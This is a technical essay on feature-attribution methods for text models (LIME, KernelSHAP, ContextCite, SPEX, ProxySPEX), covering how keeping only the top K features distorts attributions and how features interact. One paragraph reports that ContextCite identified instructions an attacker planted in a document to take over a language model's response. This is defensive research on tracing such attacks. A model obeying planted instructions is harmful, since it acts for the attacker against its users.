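Ribeiro and colleagues treat an explanation as a compromise between two costs. One is the weighted error of the surrogate g. The other, Ω(g), measures how hard g is to read. LIME looks for the surrogate that minimizes the sum:

error(g) + Ω(g)

For text, they set Ω to 0 if g has at most K non-zero coefficients, and to infinity if it has more. A surrogate that uses more than K words is therefore ruled out however accurate it is, while any surrogate within the limit gets no penalty. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, or could differ between inputs.

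Finding the best K words exactly would mean comparing every set of K words, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten words from 200. LIME therefore uses the Lasso shortcut described earlier, which Ribeiro and colleagues call K-LASSO. Lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Under a heavy penalty, every coefficient is zero. As the penalty falls, words enter the surrogate, and K-LASSO stops when K words have entered. It then refits the surrogate on those K words by least squares, without the penalty, which would shrink their coefficients. The distortion described below arises in this second fit, which has no terms for the words left out.

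### What the original tests show about K

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews, with K = 10 and 15,000 masks per explanation. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees to use at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered for each prediction. LIME recovered over 90% of these words on average. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

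In this test, K was as large as the longest correct answer, so the limit never forced LIME to leave out a word that mattered. The result is good evidence that LIME can find ten words when a model uses ten, but it doesn't show how well LIME explains a model that uses 50.

The second test is more demanding for a short explanation, because the simulated user can't see untrustworthy words that the explanation leaves out. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly marked 25% of the features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user saw LIME's ten words, subtracted the effect of the untrustworthy ones, and rejected the prediction if this changed the surrogate's output. LIME still identified trustworthy predictions more accurately than all three alternatives, for every classifier on both datasets. Ten words were therefore often enough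 for these reviews, but the alternatives were also limited to ten words, and the test didn't try other values of K.

In a third simulation, the user had to choose between two classifiers that were equally accurate on validation data but differed in test accuracy by at least five percentage points. Ten artificial features had misled the classifiers because they correlated with the label only in the training and validation data. LIME again beat the greedy method.

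The tests with people used even shorter explanations. In one, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw six explanations of six words each, then chose between two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism. The first was the classifier described earlier, which relied on message headers. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% on held-out posts to 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the same subjects. The second, trained after the researchers removed many misleading words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by accuracy on the posts would have picked the wrong classifier. With every explanation method, the workers were good at picking the better classifier, and they did best with LIME when an algorithm had chosen a varied set of examples.

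In another test, workers with no training in machine learning saw ten explanations of ten words each and marked words that the weaker classifier should ignore. After three rounds averaging 3.6 minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. A third experiment used an image classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

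These results are good evidence for showing people short explanations, but weaker evidence for fitting the surrogate with only a few words. The workers would probably have recognized the same misleading words if they had seen the six largest attributions from a surrogate that included every word, though Ribeiro and colleagues did not test this.

### What the software does by default

Current packages no longer use Lasso by default to choose words. *lime*, the manual for the R version of LIME (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2025), describes a default setting called "auto", whose method depends on how many features the user requests. For six or fewer, it uses forward selection, which adds one feature at a time, each time choosing the one that gives the best ridge regression fit. (Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients by penalizing their squares, but does not normally make them zero.)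 For more than six, it fits one ridge regression to all the features and keeps those with the largest absolute weights. In both cases, it then refits the surrogate on only the chosen features. The setting "none" ignores the limit and uses every feature.

The two procedures can choose different words because forward selection takes account of what the words already chosen can explain, whereas ranking by weight judges all the words together in one fit. A seven-word explanation may therefore differ from the six-word explanation by more than one added word. A user of LIME's original Python package described a break between six and seven features in a bug report that Lightrun reposted as *changing the num features parameter in explain instance gives very different results*. Up to six features, each larger explanation mostly extended the one before. From seven upwards, zeros and unintuitive features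 appeared. The data were private, so other people could not check the cause.

Many users never make the choice themselves. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the Python package, defaults to ten features, 5,000 samples and "auto" selection. Under the rule in the R manual, "auto" ranks features by weight when ten are requested, so the software computes attributions for every word before it discards them and refits.

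According to SHAP's documentation, KernelExplainer, its implementation of KernelSHAP, has kept ten features by default since version 0.47.0. The earlier default was called "auto", like LIME's, but worked differently. If the sample covered less than 20% of all possible masks, it selected features using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs accuracy against the number of features. Otherwise it kept every feature. By default, KernelExplainer samples 2n + 2,048 masks for n features. That is about 25% of the possible masks for 13 features and about 13% for 14, so the old default began selecting features at 14.

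The same line of code can therefore produce different explanations under different versions of the package, and a study that reports only "KernelSHAP with default settings" leaves K uncertain. Readers can't rely on announcements to work out the default either. A software warning preserved in a tutorial for Contextual AI, another explanation package, said that ten features would become the default in version 0.29, but the documented change came many releases later. The setting is part of KernelExplainer, whereas PartitionSHAP, the SHAP tool in the MExGen comparison, assigns a value to every token.

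### Twenty words of equal weight

An example with no interactions between words shows how limiting an explanation to K features changes the attributions. Suppose a model gives an empty review a probability of 0 and adds 0.05 for each word present, so a 20-word review gets a probability of 1. Removing any word lowers the probability by 0.05, so every word should have an attribution of 0.05. Leave-one-out, exact Shapley values and a LIME surrogate with all 20 words each produce this attribution for every word.

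If KernelSHAP keeps ten words, the ten dropped words get attributions of 0, and the attributions of the kept words must still add up to 1. The kept words are interchangeable, so each gets 0.10, double the true value. A reader who took the explanation literally would expect the probability to fall to 0 if the ten kept words were removed, but it would fall only to 0.5.

LIME doesn't constrain the sum of its attributions, but they also grow because its sampler tends to remove words together. To calculate the size of this effect, we ignore the proximity weights and suppose that the sampler picks the number of words to keep at random from 0 to 20, then picks which ones. The calculation has four steps.

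1. Any one word is present in half of the masks, so the variance of its 0-or-1 entry is 1/4.
2. Any two words are both present in a third of the masks. If words came and went independently, this would be a quarter. The covariance between two words is therefore 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.
3. The K fitted words can partly predict whether a dropped word is present. In the least-squares prediction, each fitted word has the same coefficient a, which satisfies 1/12 = a · [1/4 + (K − 1)/12]. This gives a = 1/(K + 2).
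4. Each of the 20 − K dropped words therefore adds 0.05/(K + 2) to the coefficient of every fitted word.

The attribution of a kept word is then

0.05 + (20 − K) · 0.05/(K + 2) = 0.05 · 22/(K + 2)

With K = 10, this is 0.092, or 0.090 if the sampler never produces an empty review. Proximity weights would change it further because they change how often the most heavily weighted masks remove words together.

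| Words kept (K) | KernelSHAP: each kept word | LIME: each kept word | R² of the LIME surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The last column gives R², the share of the variation in the model's output across the masks that the surrogate reproduces. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how faithful the surrogate is on the sampled masks. Here, an R² of 0.92 would give little indication that the explanation omits words responsible for half of the output, because the surrogate can use the fitted words to predict the effect of the missing ones as long as the masks come from the same sampler. R² also rises quickly at first and then slowly as words are added, so a flat curve doesn't show that the additional words are unimportant.

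The same reasoning applies to words of unequal weight if their effects are additive. Let R be the sum of the true attributions of the dropped words. KernelSHAP adds R/K to each kept word, and LIME, under the assumptions above, adds R/(K + 2). Because every kept word has the same amount added, the order by signed value stays the same, but the proportions change. There is no distortion if the dropped words have no effect or their positive and negative effects cancel.

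An attribution can even change sign. For example, a 50-word review might have nine words that add 0.06 each, one that subtracts 0.03 and 40 that add 0.01 each. If KernelSHAP keeps only the ten strongest words, it spreads the dropped words' total of 0.40 evenly across them, adding 0.04 to each. The word that counted against the prediction then gets an attribution of +0.01, which makes it look like weak support.

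Fitting all the words first and hiding some afterward avoids all these problems. In the 20-word example, the display would show ten words at 0.05 each and could add the total for the remaining ten, 0.50. A reader could then see that the model depends on many words, which the limited fit conceals.

The refitted coefficient of 0.092 is right for someone who wants the best ten-word predictor of the model on masks from LIME's sampler. Among those masks, a review that contains one more of the fitted words has a probability about 0.09 higher on average, because it also tends to contain more of the other words. The coefficient is therefore wrong as a measure of that particular word's influence, which is how people usually read an attribution.

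The limit also affects evaluation, because a ten-word explanation gives every other word an attribution of exactly zero and so doesn't rank them. DeYoung and colleagues average over five cuts, which would remove 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 words from a 200-word review. In the last three, at least half of the words removed would depend on how the program breaks ties among zeros. A comparison with an unrestricted method would therefore partly reflect the software's default tie-breaking.

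### What happens when K varies

The effect in practice depends on how much influence the dropped words have. In *LEMON*, Barlaug (2021) varied K for explanations of entity matching, the task of deciding whether two records, such as two product listings, describe the same thing. LEMON adapts LIME to explain each record separately while holding the other fixed. It can also copy a word from one record into the other to find out what would have made them match. The experiment used BERT-Mini, a small language model, and product listings from the Abt-Buy benchmark.

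Barlaug used two measures. In the first, a simulated user makes the fewest changes that should reverse the model's decision according to the explanation. The score combines how often the explanation suggests such a change with how often the change works. In the second, called perturbation error, he changes one, two or three features at random and compares the model's new score with the one the explanation predicts. He then divides the average error by the average size of the predicted change. For both LIME and LEMON, neither measure changed much once K reached 3. With fewer features, the surrogate was too simple to capture the model's behaviour.

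This suggests that a few words carried most of the usable information on that dataset. But K applies to each record separately, so K = 3 gives six features for the pair, and the default of 5 gives ten. The surrogates also weren't very accurate. Averaged over 13 datasets at K = 5, LEMON's perturbation error for BERT-Mini was 0.44 on matching pairs and 0.51 on non-matching pairs, so a typical error was about half the size of the predicted change. For comparison, the doubled KernelSHAP values in the 20-word example would have a perturbation error of 0.5 on the kept words.

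Barlaug's sampler may also reduce the inflation that the original LIME would produce, because it removes large groups of words together less often. It removes at most a fifth of the tokens, or five tokens in short records. A curve that is flat under this sampler may therefore not be flat under the original one.

Other results from the same experiments show that a fixed K can be too small for some inputs. When records contain much redundant information, no single token matters much, and five tokens may not be enough to change the decision. LEMON therefore starts with single tokens as features and doubles the size of the chunks until the explanation identifies a change that reverses the decision. The score for reversing BERT-Mini's decisions on matching pairs averaged 0.94 with this step and 0.76 when Barlaug fixed the features at one token. Whether five features are enough can therefore depend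 on how large they are. Landmark, an earlier method without a limit on K, beat LEMON for some non-matching pairs with a different model, and Barlaug attributes this mainly to its use of all the features.

Comparisons with KernelSHAP don't isolate the effect of K. Barlaug describes KernelSHAP as having no limit on the number of features, and its perturbation error on BERT-Mini's matching pairs was 1.00, much worse than LIME's 0.52. But KernelSHAP also weights masks differently from LIME and samples masks much further from the full input. Barlaug also used the package's default settings in 2021, when the old "auto" rule would have selected features for any record with 14 or more features, so the baseline probably did have a limit for longer records.

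Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) provide a more direct comparison, although for tables of data rather than text. They explained small neural networks on 16 datasets, with inputs converted to yes-or-no features. Each perturbation flipped every feature independently with a probability of about 0.27. They searched for the best linear surrogate with five features, subject to a condition they call anchoring: the surrogate must reproduce the model's output exactly for the input being explained. They also computed a dense surrogate, which met the anchoring condition but could use any number of features. These are the average errors on the 5,000 samples used for fitting, measured as a quarter of the squared difference on a scale from −1 to 1:

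| Dataset | Features available | Best five-feature surrogate found | Dense surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| Heart Disease | 37 | 0.162 | 0.121 |
| Speed Dating | 180 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| Communities and Crime | 367 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

Limiting the surrogate to five features reduces accuracy only slightly when there are 17 to choose from, but when there are 367, the dense surrogate has less than half the error of the five-feature one. Part of the gap on the larger datasets comes from overfitting, since a surrogate with more coefficients can match chance patterns in the sample. The solver also ran out of time on the last two datasets, so a better five-feature surrogate may exist. But 367 coefficients fitted to 5,000 samples would not normally overfit enough to halve the error, so the features outside the top five had real influence on these data.

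Koriche and colleagues care more about a second measure, relevance error, which is roughly how far the model's output moves from the original when they hold the features in the explanation fixed and vary the others. As they raised K from 1 to 8 on four of the datasets, relevance error kept falling for both of their methods, whereas Barlaug's curve had levelled off at 3. The findings are compatible because the studies used different measures, models and data, but together they rule out a general rule that three or five features are enough.

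LIME had a higher relevance error than Koriche and colleagues' exact method on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. LIME's error was typically 1.3 times as large, and on Credit Approval it was 0.043 against 0.007. Koriche and colleagues attribute this to the missing anchor. LIME's surrogate failed to reproduce the model's output for the original input in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases the gap exceeded 1, which is enough to put the surrogate on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes. Koriche and colleagues designed their methods with relevance error in mind, so some advantage on that measure is unsurprising, but LIME's failure to match the original prediction is a defect regardless.

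KernelSHAP's rule about the total is also a form of anchoring, and it doubles the attributions in the 20-word example. A surrogate with few features may therefore have to credit the kept features with the influence of the dropped ones in order to reproduce the whole prediction. Reporting only each feature's own influence would leave part of the prediction unexplained. Fitting all the features and displaying only the top K avoids this conflict, provided there are enough queries for the full fit.

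Neither study involved a large language model. For such a model, the size of the distortion would depend on whether a few words or sentences account for most of the output.

### When a small K helps

Koriche and colleagues support short explanations by citing findings from psychology that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and can reason about only four or five interacting variables. These findings concern memory and reasoning in general. A highlighted word stays on the screen, so a reader doesn't have to memorize it, but it still takes attention. The findings are therefore a good reason to display few features, but not to fit few, because a reader who is shown K words sees the same number whether the explanation was fitted with K features or with more.

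The better argument for limiting the fit is that queries cost money, which limits the number of samples. A linear surrogate can't represent interactions between words, so they act as noise in the regression. In ordinary least squares, estimating p coefficients from N samples adds an expected error of about p/N times the noise variance. KernelExplainer uses 2,448 masks by default for a 200-word review, so fitting all 200 words would add about 8% of the noise variance, compared with 0.4% for ten words. With that many samples, the full fit's added error is tolerable, and reducing it may not justify the distortion from fitting fewer words.

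With 300 queries, the same approximation gives 67% for the full fit and 3% for ten words. With fewer than 200 queries, ordinary least squares has no unique solution for 200 words, so the explainer needs a further assumption, such as a limit on K or a penalty on large coefficients. With so few queries, a small K can produce better attributions than a full fit if most words have little influence, because leaving out the weak words then adds less error than estimating them would. The 20-word example has no noise because the model is exactly linear, so leaving words out only adds error.

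Koriche and colleagues derive a sample-size guarantee that also supports keeping K small. The number of samples sufficient for a given accuracy grows roughly with the fourth power of K but only with the logarithm of the number of available features. For K = 5, 100 features and an error tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives about 2.9 million samples, and raising K to 10 would multiply this by 11. The guarantee covers the worst case. On the four datasets they examined, relevance error stopped improving much sooner, at 1,000 to 5,000 samples.

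Selecting only K features adds another source of noise. Barlaug points out that a small change in estimated importance can move a feature into or out of the top K, so two runs with different random masks may return different words. In his comparison, KernelSHAP gave the most stable explanations overall, but much of its advantage came from using more samples. For matching pairs in Abt-Buy, LIME and LEMON were about as stable as KernelSHAP when all three used the same number of masks.

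### How many queries the top K requires

Whether the chosen words are the true top K depends mostly on the gap between the word in position K and the next one. Suppose an explainer estimates each word's Shapley value by averaging m sampled contributions, each of which is the change in the model's output when the word joins a random set of other words. If these contributions have a standard deviation of s, and the two true values differ by Δ, then getting the two words in the right order 97.5% of the time requires about

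m = 2 · (1.96 · s/Δ)² ≈ 7.7 · (s/Δ)²

contributions for each word. With s = 0.2 and a gap of 0.05, that is 123. With a gap of 0.01, it is about 3,070. The cost grows with the square of the precision, so a close call at the boundary can be far more expensive than the rest of the ranking.

An explainer can save queries by no longer sampling words that are clearly inside or outside the top K and using the remaining queries on words near the boundary. It can also add each of the two borderline words to the same random sets, so that the effects the sets have on both estimates cancel when it compares them. If the two words' contributions have a correlation of 0.8, this reduces the required number of samples to a fifth.

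When the gap is zero, as with 20 words of equal value, there is no true top ten, so more queries cannot identify one. A workable goal is to select, with high probability, only words whose values are no more than a chosen tolerance below the value in position K. The tolerance then replaces Δ in the formula. With s = 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.05, the explainer again needs about 123 contributions per borderline word, however close the true values are.

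## ContextCite and ProxySPEX: how sparse a language model's dependence on its input is

Keeping only the top K features does little harm if two conditions hold. The model's dependence on its input must be sparse, meaning that the dropped features have little influence. Removing several features must also change the output by the sum of their individual effects. ContextCite, a method from 2024, relies on both conditions and does well on sentences in long documents. SPEX and ProxySPEX, from 2025, are designed for inputs where features interact, so their effects don't add up this way.

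### Removing half the sentences at a time

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a four-step method for finding which sentences of a document led a language model to generate a particular statement.

1. It draws random masks, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. For each mask, it deletes the other sentences and computes the probability p that the model gives to its original statement.
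3. It converts p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear surrogate better than probabilities do.
4. It fits the surrogate with Lasso and uses the coefficients as attributions.

Whether sentences appear to act separately depends partly on whether their effects are measured in log-odds or in probability. If removing either of two sentences divides the odds by ten, and removing both divides them by 100, the effects add up in log-odds but not in probability.

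Unlike LIME, ContextCite doesn't give more weight to masks close to the full input. It also fixes the strength of the Lasso penalty rather than K, so the number of sentences with non-zero attributions varies from one statement to the next.

Removing sentences independently also avoids most of the inflation that LIME's sampler caused in the earlier example of 20 equally important words, because whether one word is present then gives no information about the others. With enough masks, a least-squares fit using ten of the words would give each its true value of 0.05 instead of about 0.09. R² would also give a clearer warning that the explanation is incomplete, because the ten words would reproduce 50% of the variation in the output instead of 92%. However, Lasso itself shrinks the attributions somewhat, and with few masks, some words will still occur together by chance.

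### How many sentences matter

To measure sparsity, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B respond to 1,000 examples each from CNN/Daily Mail and Natural Questions. They removed one sentence of the document at a time, and called the sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement in the model's response by a factor of at least two. Often only a few sentences were relevant, even though the Natural Questions documents averaged 103 sentences.

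This count could be too low. It uses leave-one-out, so if two sentences contain the answer, neither may count as relevant. The threshold also excludes weak effects. Ten sentences that each change the probability by a factor of 1.5 all count as irrelevant, but if their effects multiply, together they change it by a factor of 58.

The surrogate's error on new masks is better evidence, because a random mask removes both of two redundant sentences a quarter of the time. On both datasets, Lasso gave an accurate surrogate after a few masks, while ordinary least squares needed many more. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, the document had 98 sentences and ContextCite used 32 masks, too few for ordinary least squares. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

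A theoretical result explains why so few masks can be enough. If only k of d sentences matter, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to k · log(d). Going from 100 to 1,000 sentences raises the number of masks by half if k stays the same. If a statement depends on ten times as many sentences, it needs ten times as many masks.

### Two scores for the attributions

ContextCite evaluates attributions with two scores. The first, the top-k log-probability drop, is comprehensiveness computed with log probabilities instead of probabilities, for k = 1, 3 and 5. The second, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), has no k and tests whether the attributions can rank the effects of arbitrary removals. For each random mask, the evaluator adds up the attributions of the sentences that remain. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the statement's actual probabilities under the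 same masks.

A rank correlation can be high even when features interact. For the two-word review "Superb, moving", where either word is enough to make the output 1, attributions of 0.5 and 0.5 predict 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the four masks, but the actual values are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The rank correlation (LDS) is 0.82, although the best linear surrogate has an R² of only 0.67. "Not bad", which needs both words, gets the same two scores.

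The main comparison used HotpotQA, CNN/Daily Mail and TyDi QA, which asks questions about whole Wikipedia articles. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity for both Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out is optimal by definition for the drop at k = 1, so ContextCite's only possible advantage there is using less compute. The TyDi QA articles average 166 sentences, and leave-one-out needs a model run for each sentence.

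On DROP, where questions about a paragraph require operations such as counting or addition, ContextCite had a lower LDS with words as features than with sentences, though it still matched or beat the other methods. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, or that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. A low LDS is consistent with either explanation.

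ContextCite also identified more influential sentences than KernelSHAP did, especially with few masks. This is probably because of how KernelSHAP samples masks. With 98 sentences, its weights imply that about 45% of masks keep or remove at most five sentences. A mask that removes a single sentence gives information about only that sentence, whereas ContextCite's masks nearly always remove between 34 and 64 sentences, so each gives information about many. The comparison used only the top-k drop, so it shows that KernelSHAP is an inefficient way to find the top few sentences, but not that Shapley values fail to measure what they are defined to measure.

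### Keeping only the top sentences

If only a few sentences matter, a model should be able to answer from those alone. To test this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the top-k sentences and had Llama-3-8B answer again. Its answers improved on Natural Questions, with k from 8 to 128, and on HotpotQA, with k from 2 to 16. On HotpotQA, however, they kept every document that contained a top-k sentence, so the model could see many more than two sentences at k = 2. Because the test measures correct answers, it shows that much of the text was unhelpful but doesn't show that this text had no influence.

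Top-K selection is simplest when an attacker has planted an instruction in the document and that instruction takes over the response. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks produced by an optimization algorithm. In some of the failures, the attack only partly worked and the response still drew on the rest of the document.

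ContextCite can also miss a statement's indirect dependence on the document. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the second sentence may get no source, because the model can work out the age from its own first sentence. Redundant sources are another problem because they violate the linear assumption. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few masks for each explanation and checking the LDS on them.

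### A cheaper route through attention

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra model runs per response. AT2, a method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), avoids most of this computation. A language model has many attention heads, components whose weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. AT2 learns one coefficient per head, then scores a piece of text by adding up the attention it receives from each head, multiplied by that head's coefficient.

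Learning AT2's coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 masks each, or 64,000 model runs. Each attribution then takes less than half as long as one model run, so AT2 uses less total compute than ContextCite after about 2,000 responses. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each example with many masks. Averaging the heads instead of using learned coefficients worked poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 was accurate for both tokens and sentences, although its training used only tokens.

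AT2 changes how much compute attribution takes, but it still assumes that separate attributions add up, so it can't represent the effect of two words that matter only in combination. It also needs the model's attention weights, so it is not a black-box explainer.

### Words that act together

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive attributions, so they don't show that "fails" is positive only because "never" precedes it.

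A simplified three-word review, "It never fails", shows how to represent this. Suppose that a classifier's score is the log-odds of a positive label and that "it" has no effect:

| Which of "never" and "fails" remain | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 4 |
| Only "never" | 0 |
| Only "fails" | −4 |
| Neither | 0 |

For each word, let s be +1 if the word is present and −1 if it is missing. Any function of three words can be written as a sum of eight terms: a constant, one term for each word, one for each pair and one for all three. Each term is a coefficient multiplied by the s values of the words in its group. This is the function's Fourier representation. Here, only two of the eight coefficients differ from zero:

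score = 2 · s(never) + 2 · s(never) · s(fails)

The representation is sparse in groups of words, which is a weaker requirement than sparsity in separate words. (Kang and colleagues use the opposite sign for s, which reverses the coefficients of groups with an odd number of words.)

The Shapley values are 4 for "never" and 0 for "fails". The second is 0 because adding "fails" lowers the score by 4 without "never" and raises it by 4 with "never". A reader could easily conclude that "fails" doesn't matter. The pair's coefficient also distinguishes the two earlier reviews that have the same Shapley values. It is −0.25 for "Superb, moving", where the words are redundant, and +0.25 for "Not bad", where both are necessary.

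When every mask is equally likely, the terms are uncorrelated, so the R² of a surrogate that keeps only some of them is the sum of their squared coefficients divided by the total for all terms except the constant. In "It never fails", keeping only the term for "never" gives an R² of 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, and no surrogate that treats the words separately can do better. Predictions made from the exact Shapley values have an R² of 0.

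### How SPEX searches for groups

A 1,000-word input has about 167 million groups of up to three words, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few of these groups have large coefficients and finds them with a method from digital communications.

1. It runs the model on 256 masks with a particular structure and converts the scores into 256 sums. Each sum adds up the coefficients of many groups, but if large coefficients are rare, many of the sums contain only one.
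2. It repeats the runs with some features switched, so that a missing word is present and a present word is missing. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of switched features. In "It never fails", switching "never" reverses both coefficients, while switching "fails" reverses only the pair's. The pattern of signs therefore identifies the group.
3. Switching one feature at a time would require as many repeats as there are features. SPEX instead switches sets of features taken from an error-correcting code, which lets it identify the group even if some signs are wrong. For 500 words, this takes about 50 repeats. The settings suit groups of up to five words.
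4. It does all this for three different sets of 256 masks. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found from the sums and searches for others that they had hidden.

For a 500-word input, the total is 39,168 model runs.

### What separate attributions miss

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as R² on 10,000 random masks per input. They tested a small BERT-based sentiment classifier, and Llama-3.2-3B on DROP and HotpotQA. The Banzhaf method they compared fits a linear surrogate to uniformly sampled masks, as ContextCite does, but uses ridge regression instead of Lasso. Faith-Banzhaf can add a term for every pair of features, which is feasible only for short inputs.

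| Task and features | Features per input | SHAP | LIME | Banzhaf | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 32–63 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, words | 256–511 | −6.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 | not feasible | 0.76 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, words | 256–511 | −5.29 | 0.43 | 0.44 | not feasible | 0.48 |
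| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 |

All the methods used the same large number of masks, so sampling noise can't explain much of the gap between Banzhaf's score and a perfect score of 1. Most of it must come from interactions between features. By this estimate, interactions account for about a third of the variation in the model's output on short film reviews and about 70% on DROP paragraphs of the same length. For the reviews, adding pairwise interactions closes most of the gap.

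SPEX does less well on long inputs. On the longer DROP paragraphs, it scores 0.48 and Banzhaf scores 0.44, so both leave more than half of the variation unexplained. For film reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX found about 100 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words. This counts only the coefficients it could detect, and the unexplained variation may come from many groups of words that are each too weak for it to find.

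SHAP's negative scores mean that its predictions were worse than always guessing the average output. Kang and colleagues call this unsurprising, because Shapley values must add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and the empty input. Their R² instead measures how well an explanation predicts the output when about half of the features are missing. Such inputs are usually off-distribution, so even a high R² may partly reflect how the model handles damaged text.

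In one case study, they changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the people, then asked whether it is true that "You should not pull the lever". The prompt also mentioned that pulling the lever could cause strain, another reason not to pull it. Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative coefficients to many words in the sentence about strain. To check this explanation, they removed the sentence, and accuracy rose to 20.8%. The result supports the explanation, but it comes from a single prompt, and SHAP also gave strongly negative values to "pulling" and "lever" in the same sentence.

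### Fewer model runs with decision trees

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when a group of features has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. This pattern makes the search more efficient. They tested it on 20 film reviews and 20 examples from MS-COCO, a set of captioned images. When they removed one feature at a time from each group among the k largest coefficients, the smaller group was also in the top k more than 80% of the time on average.

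ProxySPEX exploits this pattern with gradient-boosted trees, which are decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For "It never fails", a tree could first split on "never" and then, in each branch, on "fails". ProxySPEX fits the trees to the model's responses to random masks, converts them exactly into Fourier coefficients, and keeps the largest coefficients. The trees did poorly in simulations with ten isolated groups of five features, where smaller groups within them had no effect.

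On film reviews and MS-COCO, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same R². Across four datasets, it was about 15% to 25% more faithful than Lasso, the only method in the comparison that doesn't model interactions. But for 100 sentences, even the smallest budget that Butler and colleagues tested comes to about 1,300 runs, compared with ContextCite's 32.

In another test, the goal was to find the r features whose removal changes the output most, and the features ProxySPEX chose had more effect than those Lasso chose. When features interact, the best set to remove is not necessarily the top r features in a ranked list. In "It never fails", removing "never" takes the score from 4 to −4. If two words must be removed, the best choice is "never" and the irrelevant "it", because removing "fails" instead of "it" would bring the score back up to 0. ProxySPEX therefore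 solves an optimization problem to choose the whole set.

### How faithfulness changes with K

Butler and colleagues ran two experiments in which they kept only the k largest Fourier coefficients and measured how R² changed with k. Both experiments used film reviews of 256 to 512 words and MS-COCO examples with 60 to 85 features (image patches and caption words).

The first experiment ran SPEX until its surrogate had an R² above 0.9, then kept only the surrogate's k largest coefficients. R² rose steadily as k increased on both datasets. Some rise is inevitable, because with exact coefficients each additional term adds its squared coefficient to the variation explained. But if a handful of groups accounted for nearly all the variation, R² would jump and then level off, so the steady rise means that the smaller coefficients contribute too.

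In the second experiment, Butler and colleagues truncated the set of coefficients that ProxySPEX had extracted from its trees. A few hundred trees can produce tens of thousands of coefficients, but about 200 were enough to match the R² of the full set. The film reviews needed more coefficients than the captioned images, which Butler and colleagues attribute to the reviews' greater length.

The 200 coefficients reproduce what the trees learned, which may be only part of the language model's behaviour. If the trees reproduced 80% of the variation in the model's output, 200 coefficients would also reproduce about 80%, and keeping more would not explain the other 20%. The result shows that ProxySPEX's explanation can be compressed, but it sets only a rough lower limit on the complexity of the language model's own behaviour. Still, 200 is far more than the ten features that LIME and KernelSHAP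 commonly keep.

### Sentences, words and groups

The results for ContextCite and ProxySPEX are compatible, partly because they use different features. If "It never fails" is one sentence in a long document, removing the sentence removes both interacting words. Their interaction is included in the sentence's single attribution, which is correct for the sentence but doesn't show how its words produce the effect. ContextCite's lower LDS for words on DROP fits this explanation.

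It can't be the whole explanation, because the HotpotQA features in the SPEX experiments are sentences, and the linear surrogates still reached only 0.38 to 0.53. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, so some sentences are useful only in combination. The linear surrogates did better on longer inputs, possibly because a long document contains more sentences that play no part in any combination, but the difference could also arise because each length group contains different questions.

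The scores also measure different things. A high LDS, like ContextCite's on HotpotQA, requires the predicted effects to be in roughly the right order, while a high R² requires them to be the right size. A linear explanation can therefore look better on LDS than on R², as in the earlier example of two-word reviews, where it had an LDS of 0.82 and an R² of 0.67. The order may be enough to choose which few sentences to check, but predicting what happens after several deletions requires the sizes and possibly the interactions as well.

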